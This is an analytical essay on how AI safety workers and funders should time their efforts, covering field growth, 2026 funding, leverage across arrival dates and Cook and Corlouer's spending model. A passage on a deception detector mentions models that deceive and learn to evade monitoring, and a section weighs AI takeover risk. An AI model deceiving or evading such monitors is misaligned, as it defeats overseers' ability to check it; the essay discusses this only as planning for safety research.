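Each share w(k) now accounts for crowding as well as survival and better tools. Replacing each bracket with 1 − (1 − h)(1 − c)(1 + a) gives an exact result.

The table gives the delay cost for a 40-year career under a constant 5% hazard, with η = 0.3 and no improvement in tools.

| Growth of the field | Flat output | Output grows 30% a year to 100 times |
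|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| 20% a year for ten years, then none | 13.0% | 7.5% |
| 10% a year throughout | 11.2% | 11.6% |
| 20% a year throughout | 16.4% | 16.5% |

The last row is only for comparison, since growth of 20% a year for a whole career would make the field about 1,200 times larger. If growth stops after ten years, which is more plausible, crowding more than doubles the delay cost for someone whose output is flat but hardly changes it for someone whose output improves a hundredfold. The second person does nearly all her valuable work after the growth has stopped, as in the example of tools that improve for only five years.

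A high hazard again removes most of this protection. At 31% a year, ten years of field growth raises what she loses by delaying from 31% to 38%.

Better tools offset crowding by less than the productivity they add. Tools that make everyone 25% more productive also increase the field's total effort by 25%, which crowds the field as much as 25% more people would. If a year's progress depends on total effort to the power 0.3, one worker's contribution rises by 7%. If the number of workers also grows by 20%, her contribution falls by 6% over the year. A planner who ignored the crowding from tools would have expected it to rise by 10%. Correcting for this makes the crowding rate (1 − η) × (g + a). The correction doesn't apply under the logarithmic model, where the full 25% counts.

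### How fast the field is growing

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), the most recent detailed count, put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's count for 2022 was 400. The two totals imply growth of 40% a year, which is what Todd guessed, but part of the increase probably comes from a more thorough search, because many of the governance organisations on the 2025 list already existed in 2022. Curves fitted to the years from 2010 to 2025 give slower growth, at 21% a year for technical workers and about 30% for the rest.

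The count covers people at safety organisations, and readers pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which is listed as having 10 technical workers, estimated 18. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed as having 25, thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to transformative AI. The count also leaves out most academics who work on safety without calling it that. If these errors stay about the same from year to year, the growth rate is more reliable than the total, but the fact that safety research is moving into ordinary university departments suggests that the undercount is getting worse.

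No comparable count for 2026 has appeared, but other figures suggest faster growth. AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish this year, about twice as many as the 2025 count found in the whole field. Many of them won't find jobs in the field. The number of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025, and the first two of these conferences in 2026 accepted 999.

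With growth of 20–40% a year and η = 0.3, the crowding rate is between 12% and 21% a year. Ord's forecast implies a hazard below 7% a year, so under that forecast crowding lowers the value of later work more than the risk of arrival does. Crowding is secondary under the 31–60% hazards of Lifland and his colleagues.

### Funding in 2026 and 2027

Funding is growing much faster than the number of workers. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone.

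Other funders are expanding too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists expected giving for the year, including $350 million through Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The listed amounts total about $1.8 billion for 2026, compared with about $550 million for 2025. Many of these figures are guesses (Longview's is twice its total for the first half of the year) and some money appears twice, but these problems are unlikely to account for all of the roughly threefold rise.

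Far more could come from AI company shareholders. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimates about $40 billion a year, assuming that donors spend 10% of roughly $400 billion in assets, but warns that the possible outcomes vary widely.

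Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. If 5% of Ransohoff's figure did, that $1.85 billion a year would double this year's total. The public benefit fund may contribute little of it. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects much of its safety research to continue inside the company and wants the fund to make other kinds of giving possible, perhaps including help for workers displaced by AI. Some safety groups also won't take the money. METR told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies and their executives (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Share prices could also fall before the employees are free to sell.

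Spending the money well is also slow. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and Coefficient Giving says limited staff time is the main thing keeping it from doing more. A sensible planner would expect more money in 2027 than in 2026 but wouldn't count on a particular amount.

This outlook strengthens the case for donating early. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that if a charity will receive a great deal of money next year, a donation is worth more now. Coefficient Giving adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so resources are worth more today than in two years.

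When funding triples and the workforce grows by a third, each worker can have more computing power and support, so her work may become more valuable for a while. Later the money pays for more hiring, and crowding makes each worker's contribution less valuable. Someone who could start in 2027 may therefore lose less by waiting until 2028 than the field's growth rate would lead one to expect. But someone who could recruit or train others in 2027 has a stronger reason to do it then, because organisations with new budgets are looking for staff.

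### When experienced people gain from a larger field

The 80,000 Hours adviser whose shortcut Todd criticised replied that a larger field could make some people more valuable. If most newcomers are junior, each experienced research lead has more people to direct.

The premise is supported by interviews that MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, held in late 2025 with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They indicated that organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors, and that each senior researcher can mentor only a few before quality suffers. Many organisations therefore hire only people who need little supervision, even when they have money for more staff. These findings are impressions rather than measurements, and fewer of the interviews covered governance. MATS also has a stake in how the field describes its needs, because it trains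 people for these jobs.

A shortage of leads today doesn't show that their value will rise. Suppose a year's progress is proportional to

(leads)^0.15 × (juniors)^0.15

which keeps the combined exponent at 0.3. If the number of juniors grows by 20% a year and the number of leads stays the same, one more lead becomes 2.8% more valuable each year, and one more junior becomes 14% less valuable. But if the number of leads grows by 10% a year, the value of one more lead falls by 5% a year. It rises only if the number of leads grows by less than about 3.3%.

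Juniors eventually become leads. If that takes five years and the field has been growing at a steady 20% a year, the number of leads also grows by 20% a year, and the value of a lead's work falls by the same 12% as everyone else's. Leads become scarcer relative to juniors only when intake starts growing faster, which seems to be happening now, judging by the fellowship numbers and the new funding. The adviser's reply is therefore strongest for the next few years, and it applies to people who have the experience already or will soon. A novice who delays by a year also becomes a lead a year later, and may miss part of the period when leads are scarcest.

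AI could prolong the shortage. MATS Research reports that senior engineers get much more out of AI agents than junior engineers, who often accept badly designed code. The organisations it interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. If agents do the work that juniors once did, leads will have plenty of labour to direct even if few people enter the field, but there will be fewer jobs where juniors can learn to become leads.

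### Better information close to arrival

The adviser also argued that people who work shortly before the AI arrives will have a much better picture of what it will look like. This is a form of calendar productivity growth. To cancel a crowding rate of 12%, better information would have to make work 13.6% more useful each year, or 3.6 times as useful after ten years.

Ord guessed in 2014 that the value of specific research would rise at least tenfold. A tenfold rise over 20 years is 12% a year, slightly too little to cancel the crowding. Over ten years it is 26% a year, which is more than enough. For research aimed at a particular design of AI system, waiting could therefore have made sense in 2014, even with a fast-growing field.

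Much of the gain from waiting for a clearer picture has already arrived, because researchers can now experiment on systems that may closely resemble transformative AI. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 has little more to gain from waiting, while someone who expects it in the 2050s, from a kind of system nobody has built yet, still has a good deal to gain. Neither has the same reason to postpone field-building, because new researchers can change projects when the picture becomes clearer, but they need to have joined and learned the basics by then.

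## Whether scenarios with early arrival deserve extra weight

To decide what to work on, a researcher needs to consider both the chance of each arrival date and how much her work would achieve if AI arrived then. Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2028 and an 80% chance of arriving in 2038, and she can finish a tool for detecting deception in AI models by the end of 2027. Her tool will be one of five such tools if AI arrives in 2028 and one of fifty if it arrives in 2038. If each tool gets an equal share of the credit, hers is worth ten times as much in the early case. Weighted by probability, its value is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for 2028 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for 2038, so about 71% of its expected value comes from the less likely date.

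Leverage is how much a given effort would achieve if transformative AI arrived on a particular date, leaving aside how likely that date is. The tool has ten times as much leverage for a 2028 arrival as for a 2038 arrival. But a recruiting programme that needs eight years to produce senior researchers has almost no leverage if AI arrives in 2028.

### Two models from 2015

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared work aimed at two scenarios. In the early one, S, roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years. In the later one, L, it arrives 20 to 70 years from the time of writing. The value v of one more unit of work on either problem is the probability p of facing it, times the chance m that the extra unit solves it:

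v(S) / v(L) = p(S) / p(L) × m(S) / m(L)

To estimate m, Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows how hard the problems are, even to the nearest factor of ten. If a problem is equally likely to need 10 to 100 person-years, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000, then expanding the effort from 100 to 1,000 person-years raises the chance of success as much as expanding it from 1,000 to 10,000. The chance therefore rises with the logarithm of the total, and one more unit adds an amount proportional to 1 divided by the total. Let r be all the resources that the problem will receive before AI arrives, and n the relevance of work done now, since people can aim better at a situation that resembles the present. The direct-work model is then

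v(S) / v(L) = p(S) / p(L) × n(S) / n(L) × r(L) / r(S)

With the median estimates, this is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Work for early arrival therefore comes out about three times as valuable, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely.

That model assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model assumes the opposite. Total work on each problem grows exponentially, and the growth comes from work already done, so adding 1% to the total today leaves it 1% higher at every later date. Because returns are logarithmic, a lasting 1% increase is worth the same whenever AI arrives. Apart from probability, the only thing that matters is how large a percentage one extra unit represents, which depends on the amount of past work, k:

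v(S) / v(L) = p(S) / p(L) × k(L) / k(S)

The medians give 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work for later arrival is about half again as valuable.

The estimates came from a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They discussed the probabilities, but not the other ratios, before answering.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to later | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
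| Relevance of work done now, early to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources, later to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work, later to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Taking the lowest figure in every row gives 0.12 in the direct-work model, and taking the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and drew modest conclusions. Neither scenario outweighs the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. Work for later arrival is valuable mainly because it attracts more people, and those doing it should choose projects with that in mind.

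The inputs are now eleven years old, and the early window closes in 2035, but the formulas still work with new numbers. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The example here simplifies this to a 20% chance of arrival in exactly five years and an 80% chance in fifteen, and assumes that work done now is equally relevant to both. If the safety field has always grown by 20% a year and continues to, total work by the later date will be 6.2 times the total by the earlier one. Direct work aimed at early arrival is then worth about 1.5 times as much as direct work aimed at later arrival, which is the ratio of the probabilities (0.25) multiplied by 6.2. If growth stops after five years, the later total is only 2.7 times the earlier one, and the ratio of values falls to 0.67. Which work is worth more therefore depends on an assumption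 about the field's growth in the 2030s that nobody can check yet.

Uncertainty about that growth slightly favours the later scenario. Cotton-Barratt points out that the calculation should use the average of 1/r, which differs from 1 divided by the average of r. If the later total is equally likely to be 5 or 15 times the early one, the correct ratio is 7.5 rather than 10, because one more worker matters a great deal if the field stays small.

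The estimate of past work has probably changed most. In 2015 the researchers thought more work had gone into later arrival than early arrival. Ord suspects that people who specialise in AI risk now hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. If they have done twice as much work on early scenarios as on later ones, k(L)/k(S) is 0.5, and recruiting for later arrival is eight times as valuable under the growth model at Ord's probabilities.

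### How leverage changes the hazard

Trevor Levin's 2026 essay *Timelines to what?* starts from an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher at Redwood Research, of when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Greenblatt put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. To account for leverage, Levin multiplies the first share by 3 and the last by 1/3, then rescales all four to add up to 100%, which gives 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

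With these weights, the two-year master's degree in Levin's example is no longer worthwhile. He assumes the degree gives a 40% boost that lasts until 2036. Without leverage, the student gives up 15 points of importance and gains 18 (40% of 45), but with leverage she gives up 44 and gains 17.

Levin's multipliers are much larger than this result requires. The degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years. Levin adapted his figures from a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving on a slightly different question, and he says they could be totally wrong. The conclusion would be the same if they were off by a factor of two, but someone who doubts that early work has any extra leverage should still prefer the degree.

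His method credits each year's work only with influence on decisions made in the same period. That suits a policy adviser, whose advice matters mostly when she gives it. Research accumulates, and a result from 2027 can still help if AI arrives in 2036. For research, the leverage weights belong on arrival dates. Let ℓ(T) be the leverage of work if AI arrives in year T. Work done in year t helps only if AI arrives later than t, so its weight is the sum of f(T) × ℓ(T) over all later years. These weights take the place of the survival probabilities, and the hazard that would produce them is

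h*(t) = h(t) × ℓ(t) / (average leverage if AI arrives in year t or later)

The average weights each date by the probability it would have at the start of year t. If leverage is the same at every date, the effective hazard equals the true hazard. If leverage falls by a fraction λ each year and the true hazard is constant at h, the effective hazard is h + λ − hλ. For example, a true hazard of 5% with leverage falling by 10% a year gives an effective hazard of 14.5%.

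Ord's forecast gives about a 20% chance of arrival by March 2031, 30% between then and 2038, and 50% later. The table applies Levin's multipliers to those periods, and then the same multipliers in reverse order.

| Leverage in the three periods | Effective hazard to March 2031 | Effective hazard from then to 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 4.4% a year | 6.5% a year |
| 3, 1, 1/3 | 15.2% a year | 13.7% a year |
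| 1/3, 1, 3 | 0.7% a year | 2.6% a year |

Applying Levin's multipliers to Ord's probabilities moves the effective median from 2038 to 2030. Someone who accepts both should plan much as she would with Kokotajlo's March forecast and no multipliers. Two people who disagree about whether to hurry may therefore have the same forecast and differ only about leverage.

### Counting neglectedness twice

One of the main reasons to give early arrival extra leverage is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. The crowding rate already reflects the field's growth, so a planner who also applies this extra leverage may count that growth twice.

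How returns diminish determines whether the field's growth should be counted in leverage or in the crowding rate. In the logarithmic model, it is counted in leverage, and the crowding rate is zero. If returns diminish within each year, it is counted in the crowding rate, and neglectedness gives no reason for leverage to fall. If the field grows by 20% a year for ten years, the value of an hour is divided by 6.2 in the logarithmic model and by 3.6 in the yearly model with η = 0.3. A planner who applies both corrections counts the same growth twice and divides the value by 22.

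Returns may diminish in both ways, if each year's progress depends on the number of workers to the power 0.3 and the chance of success depends on the logarithm of total progress. Total progress then grows by a factor of only 1.7 in ten years, much more slowly than the workforce. An hour worked just before arrival is therefore worth 3.6 × 1.7, or 6.2, times as much as an hour worked just before an arrival ten years later. Levin's multipliers already include neglectedness, so anyone who uses them should leave out the crowding rate or reduce the multipliers to what better aim alone would justify.

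Risk and neglectedness overlap too. Early arrival looks more dangerous partly because less safety work will have been done by then. Multiplying the extra weight for danger by the extra weight for neglectedness counts some of the effect of that missing work twice.

### Planning when failure looks likely

Greenblatt thinks that most interventions achieve more in riskier scenarios, but this need not hold when the risk is extreme. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney describes two opposing arguments, and which one applies depends on how likely someone thinks an AI catastrophe is. Under "firefighting", a person who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, when the world is least prepared, and should work on those scenarios. Under "playing to your outs", a person who expects catastrophe by default should suppose that humanity survives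 mostly in scenarios where AI arrives late, and should plan for those scenarios because her work could make a difference there.

Both arguments follow from one curve. Suppose the chance P of a good outcome follows an S-shaped logistic curve as conditions improve, with each unit of work moving the world the same distance along it. The curve is steepest in the middle, and one more unit of work adds an amount proportional to

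P × (1 − P)

If leverage is proportional to humanity's chance of success multiplied by its chance of failure, a pessimist who puts the chance of success at 1% if AI arrives early and 20% if it arrives late gets 0.0099 and 0.16. Her work therefore has about 16 times as much leverage in the late scenario. An optimist who puts the chances at 80% and 99% gets 0.16 and 0.0099, so his work has about 16 times as much leverage in the early scenario. For someone who puts them at 40% and 60%, the leverage is the same in both scenarios.

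The pessimist's conclusion depends on the kind of work she has in mind. A reader of Ord's essay argued that if AI will arrive too soon for anyone to solve alignment, people should put more effort into delaying it. A campaign for a pause might have high leverage in those scenarios, even though research would have almost none.

Delaney lists further reasons for and against giving early arrival extra weight. Someone who prepares for early arrival can change plans if AI comes late, but there is no time to adjust in the opposite case. Switching plans later works badly for movement-building and some international agreements, which require many steps in order and can't be rushed at the end. Political conditions may also improve, so a campaigner who thinks the current US administration is unusually unlikely to regulate AI has more reason to focus on scenarios in which AI arrives after it has left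 office.

Delaney finds the case for early arrival somewhat stronger and suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's forecast, which is about 2033 in Ord's forecast and 2028 in Metaculus's. This rule of thumb is easy to use, but like planning around the median, it relies on a single date. Delaney acknowledges that the correct method is to weigh a plan's effects over all the possible dates.

### What success would be worth

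An analysis by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), adds a consideration that the other arguments leave out. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good, and that too may depend on the arrival date. Taylor and MacAskill divide the good that people can do into two parts:

- takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of a future without takeover
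- trajectory impact = improvement in a future without takeover × chance of avoiding takeover

One comparison uses three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading US companies probably achieves this, progress then accelerates suddenly, and governments have done little to prepare. In the 2035 scenario, the economy has had a decade to adapt to AI, and China may be in the lead. In the 2045 scenario, China and the US are about equally likely to lead, and progress after automation is probably slower.

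For each scenario, Taylor and MacAskill separately estimated the chance that a world without AI takeover would go on to reach a near-best future. They multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people seizes control of nearly everything, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that enough people with good values hold power, and that those people don't go wrong in working out or combining their values. Taylor puts the first probability at 76% in the 2027 scenario. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it does, and the US an 85% chance, with a 22% risk of a coup, for a total risk of about 24%.

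| AI research automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two authors differ by a factor of about five on how good the future looks for 2027, yet both rate 2035 highest. On their figures, averting a given amount of takeover risk is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 for Taylor, and 54% more for MacAskill. Sudden progress makes a coup more likely in the 2027 scenario, and the influence of authoritarian governments lowers the 2045 figures. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which narrows the gap but leaves the order the same.)

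A person should therefore concentrate on scenarios where transformative AI arrives in 2027 only if she could reduce takeover risk by about 30–50% more in them than in scenarios where it arrives in 2035. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet this condition, because early arrival would leave the field short of skilled people. Funders probably don't meet it, because organisations can't spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, whereas a slower transition might let donors pay for large numbers of human-level AI workers to do safety research. For work on improving the future rather than preventing takeover, such as guarding against coups or protecting public debate, Forethought tentatively favours 2045. The chance of avoiding takeover is higher then, so the improvements are more likely to matter, and it is unclear whether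 they would be harder to achieve.

Taylor and MacAskill warn that they might have put 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day, so the table's ranking is too unstable to settle a career decision. The distinction between direct workers and funders is better supported because it follows from how quickly each can put resources to use. But the earliest scenario leaves direct workers who start at the end of 2026 only a year, and anyone who needs several months to find and learn a job will have little leverage in that scenario.

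### Projects that take years to pay off

Ord thinks that governments and the public prepare too little for early arrival, but that specialists may be neglecting work that takes five years or more to have an effect. For example, a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. With a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

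In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value, but argues that this matters little if the project would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as a quick one. He has in mind cases like AI governance. Ord didn't know what the term meant when Allan Dafoe described it to him ten years earlier, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners.

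In a comment on Ord's essay, Greenblatt agreed with much of it but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. Besides neglectedness and risk, he argued that people can target their work better at a world that resembles today's, and that they think more clearly about concrete situations in the near future. He also forecasts an earlier arrival, with a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. If that automation is the deadline, Ord's book keeps only half its value before any adjustment for leverage.

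Weighting by leverage can lower the share of scenarios in which the book comes out in time, even on Ord's own forecast. With multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3, that share falls from 80% to 44% of the total. But those multipliers describe an average piece of safety work, and a book that starts a movement may have its greatest leverage in the late scenarios, when the movement has had time to grow. If so, a multiplier of 1/3 would understate the book's value in those scenarios.

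Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at early arrival stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. The amount of value that carries over can determine which project is better. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 20%, and a project aimed at late arrival achieves nothing if AI comes early. With equal leverage, a project aimed at early arrival is the better choice only if it keeps more than 75% of its value when AI comes late. If early arrival has three times the leverage, the project needs to keep only 25%. Safety tests designed for today's language models might keep more than 25% of their value but less than 75%, since by 2040 companies may be building something quite different. Another commenter doubted that planning for early arrival does little harm if AI comes late, because AI companies can use the belief in early arrival to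 justify pushing ahead.

A person's own leverage also changes as she gains experience. Her best year to aim for is when her ability multiplied by the leverage of AI work peaks, which happens when the percentage rise in her ability no longer makes up for the percentage fall in leverage. Todd told 80,000 Hours that the best year is where the two curves cross, which is not quite right because the crossing point depends on the units. If leverage falls by 12% a year, ability has to rise by 13.6% to compensate. Someone who improves by 40% in her first year, 36% in the second, and four points less each year after that reaches her best year after seven years. An expert who improves by 5% a year passed the peak long ago, so her best year is the earliest one. This is why Todd advises students to aim for somewhat later arrival and established people to concentrate on early arrival. Multiplying ability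 and leverage at each date by the probability of arrival then shows which scenario matters most to a particular person.

Ord thinks these differences between people are a reason to specialise. Somebody should be working on each plausible date, but no individual has to prepare for all of them. An employee at an AI company can concentrate on the next two years while a civil servant with a rare chance of rising to a senior post spends ten years pursuing it, even if both have the same forecast. Ord thinks the fear of wasted effort distorts such choices, because people imagine feeling foolish if AI makes a long project obsolete, even though starting it may have been the right decision. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that the same fear would make people avoid early scenarios, because twenty years spent on a 1% chance would probably look like a waste.

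It is harder to say whether the field as a whole now gives too much weight to early arrival. Ord suspects it does but admits he can't see the full range of work under way, and Levin isn't sure the present allocation differs much from what his leverage weights imply.

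## Spreading a whole field's effort over time

A field that has decided how much weight to give each arrival date still has to decide what to do first. One person's choices barely change what others should do, but a field's choices in 2027 affect how many people it has in 2032 and what they know. Ord's 2014 essay sorted safety work into kinds best done early and kinds best done late. Later models quantified the question, though mostly for when to spend money.

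### Which work belongs early

Ord's one reason to work later is that distant problems are hard to foresee. His four reasons to work earlier are course-setting (finding out whether the field is heading the right way), self-improvement (lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep), growth (using labour to get more labour later) and serial depth (the number of steps that must follow one another).

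Poor foresight is a bigger problem for a detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs of deception (an alignment task) than for a law that makes AI companies report safety incidents (a governance task). Ord pointed out in 2026 that there were no large language models nine years earlier, so a detector built then would have suited a different kind of system. A law that defines incidents by the harm they cause goes out of date more slowly.

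Course-setting for the detector means checking early whether its signal tracks deception or only something that resembles it, such as role-play. For the law, it means finding out, before anyone drafts the details, whether reporting is the right duty to impose. Self-improvement might mean building shared software for running experiments, or earning a ministry's trust by giving it reliable advice, both of which help every later project. Growth means training newcomers to work on detectors, or bringing other organisations into a coalition for the law.

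Both tasks also have steps that must be done in order. Researchers need models that deceive reliably before they can test a detector, and they need a working detector before they can see whether models learn to evade it. A government has to consult, legislate and set up an office before it can receive its first report, and hiring more lobbyists won't shorten the consultation.

Flexible resources such as money, political influence and capable people lose the least value when foresight is poor, because they can be directed at specific problems later. Ord therefore recommended building these resources first and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, wins academic respect or keeps a movement going.

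That order doesn't depend on Ord's expectation that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away, but the size of the gains does. Ord thought an extra hour of early movement-building could well produce a hundred extra hours of labour later. If each hour's contribution grows by 20% a year, a hundredfold increase takes 25 years. At 40% a year, it takes 14. Over five years, one hour would become only 2.5 hours at the lower rate and 5.4 at the higher rate.

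He wanted more course-setting, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade", with more direct research in later decades. That decade ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule, the field should now shift towards direct work.

### Steps that must follow one another

Serial depth was the consideration Ord felt least sure of. The business examples he knew suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

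A toy example in *a note about differential technological development* supposes that aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that people can do in parallel. The other 100 form four chains, each of which takes 25 years however many people help. The roughly 1,100 people counted in the field in 2025 could supply 1,000 person-years in less than a year, but they would still need 25 years to finish. If AI is 26 years away and a project shortens that to 24 years, the chains can't be completed in time, however much the project adds to the rest of the research.

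The essay's figure of 25 years is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. If 25 years were right, the outlook would be poor, because Ord's 2026 forecast gives at most about a 40% chance that transformative AI is more than 25 years away.

A chain of n years succeeds only if AI takes longer than n years to arrive, so starting a year late lowers its chance of success by the fraction h(n + 1), the hazard rate in year n + 1. On Ord's forecast, each year of delay lowers the chance of success by about 6.5% for a ten-year chain and about 2% for a 20-year chain. The longer chain is less likely to succeed but no more urgent. Unlike with other work, a larger field can't make up the time lost on either chain.

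AI agents could make this difference more important. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research effort is limited by either raw effort or the means to divide, coordinate and combine it, whichever is scarcer. Agents will add a lot of raw effort, so it makes sense to start long chains of dependent steps now and leave tasks that split easily until agents can do them cheaply.

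A chain of research that produces no usable results until its last step is a poor choice when transformative AI may come soon. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that AI developers need an "anytime" approach, meaning one they could put in place if AI arrived early. This favours long projects that produce usable results along the way over those that don't.

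### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) contains the most detailed model of a whole field's schedule, in this case its schedule for spending money. In the model, one funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence. Research covers technical knowledge and skilled researchers. Influence is control over how companies develop AI, through anything from personal contacts to legislation.

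The model tracks the funder's money M, research R and influence I. With Cook's best guesses, and with yearly spending x in millions of dollars, they change each year by

- money: r(t) × M − x_R − x_I
- research: x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R
- influence: c(t) × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

The funder starts with $4 billion. Unspent money grows at a rate r(t), which starts at 20% a year because new donors were joining quickly, then falls towards 8.5%. The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 produce diminishing returns, so doubling a year's spending buys only 23% more research or 15% more influence. The factor I^0.3 makes influence easier to gain for those who already have some. c(t) is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. It was 0.6 in 2022 and eventually falls to 0.02 as more groups compete for AI developers' attention.

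The main reason to spread spending over time is that returns diminish within each year, which is also why ten people working for ten years can achieve more than 100 people working for one year.

Research and influence combine into preparedness, Z:

Z = (γ × R^0.3 + (1 − γ) × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

Here γ is the weight on research, and the exponent 0.3 lets one partly replace the other. The chance of a good outcome if AI arrives at that point is

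Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (Z − Z₀)))

The published formula omits the "1 /". Without it, the chance would be greater than one and would fall as preparedness rises. The corrected formula gives the S-shaped curve from the argument about firefighting and playing to your outs. The curve reaches 50% when Z equals Z₀, and l sets its steepness.

Three difficulty levels differ in the starting chance of success and in l. The easy case starts at 25% with l at 0.20, the medium case at 10% with 0.10, and the hard case at 4% with 0.05. Reaching a 50% chance takes 5.5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

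The funder maximises the chance of success averaged over all arrival dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) × f(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where f(t) is the arrival density and the 2% discount covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

A stripped-down version shows how the hazard rate enters. Suppose the hazard is constant and every unit of research raises the chance of success equally. A dollar saved for a year grows by r, but the research it buys is less likely to come in time by the fraction h. With returns exponent η, spending should then change by about (r − h) / (1 − η) a year, and the best share of capital to spend each year is about

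(h − η × r) / (1 − η)

With r at 8.5% and η at 0.3, a hazard of 5% a year implies spending 3.5% of capital a year, 10% implies 11%, and 20% implies 25%. Each extra percentage point of hazard adds 1.4 points to the spending rate.

### What the model recommends

The table gives the average share of capital spent each year from 2022 to 2030 in the full model. It shows a range where the published text gives different figures for the same case.

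| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. About half the recommended spending goes to research and half to influence.

If AI will probably come by 2030 (the first column), a harder problem calls for faster spending. With a later median (the other two columns), a harder problem makes it worthwhile for the funder to save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. A funder with a tenth of the money also saves more, and one with ten times the money spends much faster.

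The gains from good timing are moderate. Compared with spending a constant 4% of capital, the best schedule raises the model's measure of success by 12–39% if the median forecast for transformative AI is 2030, and by 2–12% if it is 2050. A funder who spent each year's investment returns would usually do only 5–15% worse than the best schedule. Ten times as much money would roughly double the measure, from 0.32 to 0.67.

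When Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year. When the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, but these figures are probably a better guide than the 35% in the corner of the table, because nobody knows the inputs.

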